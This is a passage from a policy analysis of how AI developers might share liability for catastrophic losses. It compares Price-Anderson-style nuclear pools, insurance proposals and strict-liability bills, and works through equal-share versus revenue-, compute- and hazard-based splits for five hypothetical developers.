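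The government would set Trout's fee by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30 percent of experts gave an estimate that the group had predicted only 15 percent would give, that estimate would earn a high score. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to do the same. Developers would still gain from understating the risks, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when calculating its fee.

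The income could pay for safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers chose to support.

Trout's sample survey question concerns the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and doesn't mention the developer's precautions. Like the old nuclear fee, a fee based on the answers would be no lower for a developer that took more precautions. The survey could cover particular companies instead, but developers might then exaggerate the dangers of their rivals' models.

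### Three layers of cover

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, discuss several ways to pay for AI catastrophes, including a developers' mutual, Friedman's shared liability and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. They also suggest a government backstop modelled on Price-Anderson, in which insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, and the government would cover the rest. They describe the chapter as preliminary and don't give a rule for dividing the industry's share among developers.

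They expect the mutual to do the most for safety, by spreading good practice, funding research that no single company would pay for, and applying peer pressure. They also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models. These scores would be especially useful for setting unequal premiums, since no private inspector could produce them.

CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop. It mentions private cover of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Retrospective premiums would fund the pool, as in the nuclear industry. CSIS doesn't say how to divide the premiums, or whether AI developers, insurers or both would pay them. If only insurers paid, developers would have little reason to watch one another.

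CSIS gives more attention to the trigger. It wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. The parties argued for years about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and settled in January 2024.

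Although both papers describe the US nuclear system as having a third layer that the government pays for, large reactors lost their government indemnity in 1982, and Congress's current promise of further help has no set amount. A firm federal promise to pay for AI losses would therefore be more generous to developers than the current Act is to owners of large reactors. The gradual withdrawal of the old indemnity would be worth copying.

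The two papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. CSIS draws on the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, and the non-profit Fathom sponsored CSIS's research and employs one of that report's 37 authors. CSIS also recommends licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems, an idea Fathom developed. The report's other authors include staff of AIUC, insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They know the market well, but many work for companies that would sell the insurance or pay for it. The report says its authors don't necessarily endorse all its claims.

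*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a different role for the industry pool, which would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. Developers would have to buy private insurance, and federal reinsurance would cover the rare disasters. A pool that paid claims regularly, unlike the nuclear pool, would collect the loss data that insurers lack, making it easier to base members' premiums on their risk.

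*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a scheme like Price-Anderson for a wider range of AI, including medical risk tools and self-driving cars. Henson argues that AI harms, like those of early nuclear power, are too unpredictable for ordinary insurers to price. The article develops a pricing model, which would probably have to rest on expert judgment at first, much as ANI's premiums do. Neither Stetler's abstract nor Henson's includes a rule for dividing a shared loss.

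The table compares the more detailed plans.

| Plan | What triggers payment | Who pays, in order | Cap on liability | How developers share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024, compulsory insurance | A "Critical AI Occurrence" | Developer's insurer | Yes, well above what a developer could pay | Separate policies, or a mutual with no stated rule |
| Trout, 2024, government indemnity | Disasters too large to insure | Government | None stated | Fees in advance, based on estimated risk |
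| Trout, 2025 | Catastrophes named in the law | A mutual or a joint pool of insurers | Optional | Left open |
| Friedman | Damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay, or another threshold | Responsible developer, then the others | None stated | In proportion to riskiness |
| Trout and colleagues | Left open | Insurers, industry, government | Left open | Left open |
| CSIS | A model failure that an official certifies | Insurers, industry, government | None stated | Left open |

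### What the plans take from nuclear history

None of the proposals in the table includes equal shares. CSIS comes closest because it would use retrospective premiums, but it values them because the industry would pay before the government does, and that benefit doesn't depend on how members divide the cost.

Trout's case for compulsory insurance depends on the example of ANI, NEIL and INPO. ANI has no competitors for its liability policies, so it can share safety advice without helping a rival insurer. Trout expects AI insurers to be in the same position, because they would have to pool their money to offer enough cover. They would then have reason to pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. This is plausible, but ANI and NEIL both charge by risk, so their record is better evidence for unequal premiums than for equal ones.

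The 2024 paper also cites the dismissal of Peach Bottom's top executives as a sign of INPO's power, though the NRC had already closed the plant. Trout does count the threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked. A developers' mutual without a strong regulator behind it would copy only part of the nuclear arrangement.

The strongest criticism of flat charges in these papers is Trout's 2025 criticism of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout argues that funds like this do nothing to offset the moral hazard they create, and make sense only alongside strict regulation. Much the same criticism applies to the nuclear secondary layer, and it would apply more strongly to an AI pool with equal shares, because AI developers have no strict regulator.

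*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a comparison of ways to insure AI losses, finds pools and mutuals most plausible for companies with similar AI risks. Such companies might readily accept equal shares. Frontier developers' risks differ enough that the safer developers could refuse to join a voluntary pool, so equal shares would probably have to be compulsory.

### Can insurers tell a careful developer from a careless one?

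In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurance would make AI much safer. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers have found it hard to judge how well a particular company protects itself. According to Trout's summary, they predict that AI premiums would depend mainly on things insurers can easily check, such as the scale of a company's operations and the industries that use its products.

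Trout accepts much of this but makes three replies. A government agency would face the same difficulty, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, and a mutual could at least draw on it. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with extra login checks. Even a crude premium based on scale would make companies pay something in advance for the risks they create, which might lead them to release fewer products or release them more slowly.

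A premium based on scale gives a developer a reason to do less, but no reason to do the same work more carefully. It would improve on equal shares mainly by charging small developers less than large ones. Making cover conditional on safeguards is a better answer, because an insurer can check whether a developer has a safeguard without knowing exactly how much risk it removes. But someone still has to know which safeguards work. Even Transformer's pro-insurance article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, says that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour until they can model the risks.

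Trout's review of other catastrophes suggests that insurers have priced known dangers, such as reactor accidents, fairly well even with little data, but have been surprised by dangers they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks. Trout therefore suggests that the law require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

CSIS agrees with the sceptics about cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' precautions. It also reports that Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard data on AI incidents, because insurers are unlikely to produce it themselves. That data would help an AI pool whether or not the sceptics are right about insurance.

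The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, its proposed public backstop would never be needed and would cost nothing. That reply is too optimistic, because companies may take less care once they expect public money after a disaster. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect.

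### Strict liability without a pool

Insurance and pooling have little effect on developers who don't expect to be liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI policy, that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. Friedman says much the same about shared liability.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would supply that liability. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Its bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused any of these harms:

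- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supports the bill, arguing that victims can't be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories.

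The bill has no cap on damages, no pool and no insurance requirement, though it limits most civil penalties sought by a state's attorney general to $5 million per violation. Like the Price-Anderson Act, it directs claims under its rules at one part of the industry, by exempting businesses that only use or sell a frontier model. Victims could still sue those businesses under other laws.

Several developers could be liable for the same harm if each helped to build the model, for example when one company modified another's. A victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and that company could then recover money from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer with no part in the model would owe nothing, which is fairer to careful companies than any pool. Each developer would also have a strong incentive to prevent harm, as long as it could pay for the damage.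 Once the damage exceeded what the responsible developers own, victims would not be fully compensated, and the incentive would stop growing with the size of the harm.

Friedman designed the pool to work with any liability rule, so it could be combined with the bill. The bill would determine who was liable, and the pool would provide more money if those liable couldn't pay.

One clause of the bill could obstruct a pool, because it voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer against these claims. The Future of Life Institute seems to have aimed the clause at developers that push liability onto their customers, a practice criticized in the bill's findings. Read literally, however, it would also void an ordinary liability policy, because an insurer is not a frontier developer. It might also void cover from a mutual that was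 a separate company. A court might interpret the clause more narrowly, but a legislature that wanted developers to carry insurance would do better to add an exception. An agreement among developers to pay one another's claims directly would be valid even on the literal reading.

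## An equal-share pool of five AI developers, worked through

The detailed plans for an AI pool either charge riskier developers more or leave the split undecided. This example uses equal shares instead. Five invented developers, A to E, have yearly revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion. One of them causes a catastrophe, insurance pays the first part of the damage, and the five must split the remaining $20 billion equally.

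### Four ways to split $20 billion

With equal shares, each developer owes $4 billion, which is about a month's revenue for A and four years' revenue for E. The table also splits the loss by revenue, by computing power and by hazard, meaning each developer's yearly chance of causing a loss this large. The computing shares (35, 30, 25, 8 and 2 percent for A through E) and the hazards (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 percent) are assumptions. The hazards add up to 1 percent, or one such loss a century, and B is twice as likely as A to cause one. The percentages in the table are payments as a share of each developer's yearly revenue.

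| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power | By hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($50 billion) | $4 billion (8%) | $10 billion (20%) | $7 billion (14%) | $4 billion (8%) |
| B ($30 billion) | $4 billion (13%) | $6 billion (20%) | $6 billion (20%) | $8 billion (27%) |
| C ($15 billion) | $4 billion (27%) | $3 billion (20%) | $5 billion (33%) | $4 billion (27%) |
| D ($4 billion) | $4 billion (100%) | $0.8 billion (20%) | $1.6 billion (40%) | $3 billion (75%) |
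| E ($1 billion) | $4 billion (400%) | $0.2 billion (20%) | $0.4 billion (40%) | $1 billion (100%) |

Equal shares would probably bankrupt D and E. Shares based on hazard might also bankrupt them, because their revenue is so small compared with the damage they could do, even though they are the least likely to cause the loss. Reactor owners mostly avoid this problem because their reactors are fairly alike. In 2011 the largest US reactor had less than three times the capacity of the smallest, whereas A has fifty times E's revenue.

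Splitting the loss by revenue spreads the burden evenly, but developers' revenues change very quickly. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. By November its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had reached $81 billion, but the company warned that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. A pool that used the previous year's accounts could badly undercharge a company growing this fast, or overcharge one whose sales had just collapsed.

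### A charge the smallest member can afford

When Congress set the first nuclear premium, it worried about what the smaller utilities could afford. Suppose a developer can afford a tenth of its yearly revenue. E can then pay $100 million, so five equal charges raise only $0.5 billion, or 2.5 percent of the loss. If each developer instead pays a tenth of its own revenue, the pool raises $10 billion. With *a* for the affordable fraction, *N* for the number of members and *R* for revenue, the most each kind of pool can raise is

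equal shares: *a* × *N* × *R*(smallest)

shares by revenue: *a* × ( *R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*N*) )

An equal-share pool could raise more by leaving out the smallest developers. It could raise $1.6 billion without E, $4.5 billion without D and E, and $6 billion with only A and B, but A alone could pay only $5 billion. The pool that raises the most would therefore leave out three of the five developers and still raise less than a third of the loss.

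The members could also pay over several years, as reactor owners would. If each paid 5 percent of its revenue a year, they would cover the whole $20 billion in four years with shares proportional to revenue, but E would need 80 years to pay an equal share.

A real pool might include companies smaller than E. According to CSIS, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If the smallest of five members were at that threshold, charging each member a tenth of the smallest member's revenue, or $50 million, would raise $250 million in total, less than the insurance OpenAI reportedly has for itself.

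### Bearing a fifth of the loss

The owner of a single reactor bears about 1 percent of the shared cost of its own accident. In a pool of five equal shares, a developer would bear 20 percent, roughly the same share as a utility with twenty reactors. Each of its rivals would also bear 20 percent, so they would have much more reason to watch it.

Suppose B halves its yearly hazard from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, which reduces the pool's expected loss by $40 million a year. Under equal shares, B saves $8 million of this and the other four developers save $32 million between them. The $32 million is about a third of what INPO spent in 2010 on inspecting and supporting the whole US nuclear industry.

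Shares based on revenue are easier to afford but give small developers less incentive to take precautions. E would bear only 1 percent of a loss it caused, no more than the owner of a single reactor would. If B halved its hazard, A would save $20 million a year and B only $12 million.

A pool could also encourage developers to share safety research. Trout argues that developers do too little of it partly because rivals can benefit from it without paying. Suppose A discovers a technique that halves the hazard of any developer that uses it. Under equal shares, A would save an expected $4 million a year by keeping the technique to itself and $20 million by sharing it with the other four.

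However, these savings are tiny compared with what developers might gain by releasing a better model first. B earns about $3.4 million an hour, so the $8 million it saves by halving its hazard is less than two and a half hours of revenue. If the loss were ten times as likely, the saving would still be only about a day's revenue. Trout describes competition for market share as an existential race that skews developers' research spending, and an equal charge would probably do little to slow that race.

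The 20 percent figure also overstates what a company would bear if it couldn't pay its full share. If E had only $500 million to lose, it would bear at most 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss, whatever the pool's rules.

### When members can't pay

If the owner of a single reactor defaulted, the nuclear pool would lose about 1 percent of its money. If C defaulted, the AI pool would lose $4 billion, or a fifth. D and E probably couldn't pay in full either. If none of the three paid anything, A and B would have to pay $10 billion each to raise the whole $20 billion, or 20 percent of A's revenue and 33 percent of B's.

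The company that caused the catastrophe would be especially likely to default, because it would be losing customers and facing lawsuits. But the catastrophe could reduce every member's income. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. They warn that many businesses might stop using AI after a catastrophe, especially if insurers withdrew their cover. They note that insurers withdrew cover after the September 11 attacks, which grounded commercial aircraft and halted major construction projects.

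Milder events have already affected several developers at once. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) write that leading AI companies then placed tighter restrictions on their own models. The Trump administration has also used export controls to restrict two later Anthropic models. After a catastrophe, the government might temporarily restrict every company's most capable models.

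If revenues fell by 30 percent, C's equal share would rise from 27 to 38 percent of its revenue, while its costs might hardly fall. Anthropic earns 80 percent of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, often with no long-term commitment. Its computing contracts can last for years, and one equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) puts the company's commitments at $441 billion.

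The largest developers also differ in how easily they could pay. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and an equal share of $4 billion would have been slightly more than that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but most of this was a change in the accounting value of Anthropic's financing. Its operating loss of $693 million is a much better guide to its ability to pay.

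OpenAI would find the payment harder. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year. OpenAI would probably have to raise the $4 billion from investors, who might be reluctant after an AI catastrophe. Revenue is therefore a crude measure of what a developer can afford, though still a much better one than counting companies.

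An AI pool could copy the NRC's yearly solvency checks, but it would need more security than a promise to pay. The government might find it hard to enforce the debts, because bankrupting one of the few main suppliers could disrupt thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with the catastrophe. The pool could make each member deposit the first year's payment in advance. At 5 percent of revenue, the five developers would deposit $5 billion in total.

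### What makes equal shares workable for reactors

The equal nuclear charge works as well as it does partly because reactor owners have four things that AI developers mostly lack.

| Condition | US reactor owners | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A unit to count | Licensed reactors | None agreed |
| Similar members | Reactors of broadly similar size and technology | Very different revenues, finances and products |
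| One regulator | The NRC licenses and inspects every plant | No federal licence, and only a few state laws |
| Little competition over the technology | Owners share lessons and inspectors | Developers race to release better models |

Even in the nuclear pool, counting reactors produces odd results near the size limits. But the owner of a large reactor can't reduce its charge by renaming the reactor or dividing it in two on paper. An AI developer might be able to reduce its charge in a similar way, depending on what the pool counted.

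If the AI developers' models shared a weakness, equal shares would be fairer, but attackers might exploit the weakness in all of them at once, leaving the pool with no unaffected members to pay. By contrast, a reactor accident does most of its physical damage in one region, so the owners of distant reactors could usually keep operating and contribute.

### Companies, models or computing power

Companies are the easiest unit to count, but charging each company the same would reward mergers. If D and E merged, the pool would have four members owing $5 billion each. The merged company would owe $3 billion less than D and E had owed separately, and A, B and C would each owe $1 billion more, even though none of them had become safer or more dangerous.

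Charging per model seems closer to charging per reactor, but developers release many versions of a model, and it is hard to say when a new version becomes a new model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. A count of released models would miss these systems.

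The pool could count only models above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppose the pool used that threshold, and one company trained ten models with 2 × 10^25 operations each while another trained a single model with 10^27. The first would owe ten shares and the second one, even though the second had used five times as much computing power in total. Developers would also have a reason to keep models just below the threshold, as reactor designers have a reason to stay just below 100 megawatts.

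A charge on total computing power would avoid both problems and include models that a company used only internally. It seems the best of the three units, though like other charges based on size it would not reward care. The pool would have to update the charge as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power. The European law accounts for this problem by letting regulators consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of business users.

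### Who would grade the developers

To charge careless developers more, a pool would need someone to identify them. Kierans and colleagues say that developers disclose so little about their safety practices that outsiders find their claims difficult or impossible to verify. Recent laws may help. Illinois now requires frontier developers to obtain independent audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But according to CSIS, the state does not license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach any legal consequence to their findings.

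Connecticut will license up to five independent verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Congress has not passed, would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier within a year, and again every six months. These verifiers would see unredacted documents, assess each developer's safety framework and report weaknesses in its controls. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. A pool that relied on state audits might therefore lose some of its information if the draft passed before federal verifiers were ready.

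Even good audits would not necessarily show which developer was most likely to cause a catastrophe. If all five met the standard, the pool would learn little about how their risks differed, just as the NRC learned little from Davis-Besse's green grades. To rank the developers, the pool would need finer grades, like INPO's.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for lenient ones. Companies did this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, whose sponsor developed the idea of licensed verifiers, replies that the state bills ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that verifiers could lose their licences. These rules would help, but a verifier could still lose a client by being strict. A pool could remove that pressure by choosing the verifiers itself and paying them from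 members' dues. Since A would pay half of any dues based on revenue, the pool would also need to stop A from choosing its own verifiers.

### Sharing information under antitrust law

To monitor one another, members would have to share some information about accidents and near misses, which could invite lawsuits. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The complaint relies on public statements, including one in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

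AI companies have asked for a broad exemption from antitrust law, with little success so far. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration is suspicious of the request, and critics of the industry call it a ruse in Hanley and Rao (2026), *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators have sought narrower exemptions. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they tried to add one to the annual defence bill. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July 2026 bill that would cover developers who share information about threats.

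A pool that only insures its members and grades their safety may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department could provide this guidance in a business review letter, which says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

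The pool could reduce the legal risk by having independent staff collect test results and incident reports, then give members only grades and general safety lessons. Members wouldn't need to discuss prices or release dates. Withdrawing cover from a developer just before a release would be riskier, because its rivals could look as if they were blocking a competing product. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that a Supreme Court decision might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

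A law that made membership compulsory and specified when the pool could refuse cover would make these decisions easier to defend. The law would also have to treat small developers fairly, because under equal shares A would owe 8 percent of its revenue and E 400 percent. Smaller developers would then have good reason to call the pool itself a barrier to competition.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

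Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or change the models. An open-weight developer may earn little from a widely used model, so a revenue threshold of $500 million might exclude it from the pool. Charging by computing power would include it, because training uses the same amount whether the developer sells the model or gives it away.

Charging for risk is harder with open-weight models. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw them or stop users from removing safeguards, so a higher premium next year would not make that release safer. The pool would therefore have to assess the model before its release, when the developer could still change it or decide not to publish it.

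Foreign developers could be hard to bring into the pool. Every commercial reactor in the United States needs an NRC licence, but an American can download a model from a company with no US office. Congress could require foreign developers to join the pool and deposit money before they sold AI services in the country, but it would have little power over a developer that only published weights abroad. CSIS reports that China is building a state-backed reserve for AI risks, so American developers might also complain that their foreign rivals had cheaper protection.

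The pool would have to decide whether to pay for catastrophes caused by nonmembers. Suppose an outside developer has a 0.3 percent yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss. If the pool covered it, each member's expected cost under equal shares would rise from $40 million to $52 million a year. Government money seems better suited to these losses, since the members would have no way to inspect the outsider and could do little to prevent them.

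### Can anyone rank the risk?

The best argument for equal shares is that nobody can yet reliably rank AI developers by hazard. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. A developer's record with last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to its next one. If a pool charged by hazard and confused A with B, A would owe $8 billion instead of $4 billion, and B, which is twice as dangerous as A, would owe $4 billion instead of $8 billion.

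Ratings would also encourage lobbying. Shifting one percentage point of a $20 billion bill to another company would save a developer $200 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists and lawyers. With only five members in the pool, each could easily calculate what any proposed formula would cost it. The US nuclear suppliers' pool still seems to have no final formula, even though its members have less money at stake.

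But equal shares would not prevent lobbying. D and E would lobby to stay out of the pool, since membership could bankrupt them. A would owe $4 billion under equal shares and $10 billion if the pool charged by revenue, so it could spend a lot defending equal shares and still save money. The members would also argue about the definition of a frontier developer, since an equal charge would depend entirely on it.

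Insurers can also rate risks without a long record of losses. ANI relies mainly on judgment to price reactor liability. Carpenter and colleagues describe a broader example from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. The terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants would cause more than $240 billion of losses.

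Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would be very useful for deciding how large a pool should be, but less useful for dividing the cost, because insurers take the attack as given and estimate only the damage, not how likely the attack is or which company is most likely to make it possible. The Treasury could come closer to ranking the developers by asking how much each one's safeguards would have reduced the loss.

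Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use safety tests in place of loss records and give discounts for particular safeguards. Underwriters could probably use this evidence to separate a clearly careless developer from the others, even if they couldn't say whether its risk was two or three times as high. They could then sort developers into a few broad grades with modest differences in price, which would limit the damage from grading mistakes.

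### Two hybrid rules

Under one hybrid rule, the responsible developer would first pay a set amount, for example a fifth of its yearly revenue, and all five developers would then split the rest of the loss in proportion to revenue. If B caused the $20 billion loss, B would pay $10.2 billion in total, A would pay $7 billion, and the other three would together pay $2.8 billion. This rule needs no safety grades, and large developers could afford it if they were allowed to pay over several years.

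Another hybrid would set each payment as a multiple of a rated premium, as NEIL does. Suppose the developers form a mutual that sells them ordinary liability cover for $2 million per $1 billion of revenue, and charges 50% more for a poor safety grade. If only B has a poor grade, it pays $90 million a year and the five pay $230 million in total. After the catastrophe, A would owe $8.7 billion, B $7.8 billion and the other three together about $3.5 billion.

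To raise $20 billion this way, the mutual would need to charge each member 87 times its premium. NEIL's limit of ten times the premium would raise only $2.3 billion. Because catastrophes are rare, premiums that seem reasonable in an ordinary year are very small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. The mutual could use the ratings to set members' shares, but it would need a much higher limit than NEIL's, or a separate limit tied to revenue.

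The next table shows who benefits if B halves its hazard and, under the rated rule, earns an ordinary grade. The total saving, which excludes the change in B's ordinary premium, is $40 million a year under every rule, because the rules only change how the developers divide it.

| Rule | B saves per year | The other four save per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $8 million | $32 million |
| Shares by revenue | $12 million | $28 million |
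| Responsible developer pays first | $20 million | $20 million |
| Multiples of a rated premium | $30 million | $10 million |
| Shares in exact proportion to hazard | $40 million | $0 |

Both hybrids give B a stronger incentive to improve than equal shares do, and still give its rivals a reason to watch it. The rated rule would also cut B's ordinary premium by $30 million a year, a saving it would receive whether or not a catastrophe happened. But too large a penalty would discourage the developers from watching each other. If a poor grade doubled the charge, the other developers would pay about $4 million a year more after B improved, because B's share of the bill would fall faster than the risk did.

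Neither hybrid does much to restrain E. If E caused the catastrophe under the first, it would pay about $400 million, which is 40 percent of its revenue but only 2 percent of the loss. Under the second, a poor grade would cost E less than $2 million a year in premiums and expected payments.

E could instead buy $500 million of insurance for losses it caused, the amount CSIS mentions for the first layer of a federal scheme. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout for smaller policies, this would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, or 3 to 5 percent of E's revenue. The insurer would then have $500 million of its own at risk and a good reason to inspect E. If the law required developers to have this insurance before releasing a frontier model, the insurer could also refuse to cover E until E fixed a serious problem. The prospect of refusal would probably matter more than any share of the pool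 to a company too small to pay for the damage it might cause.
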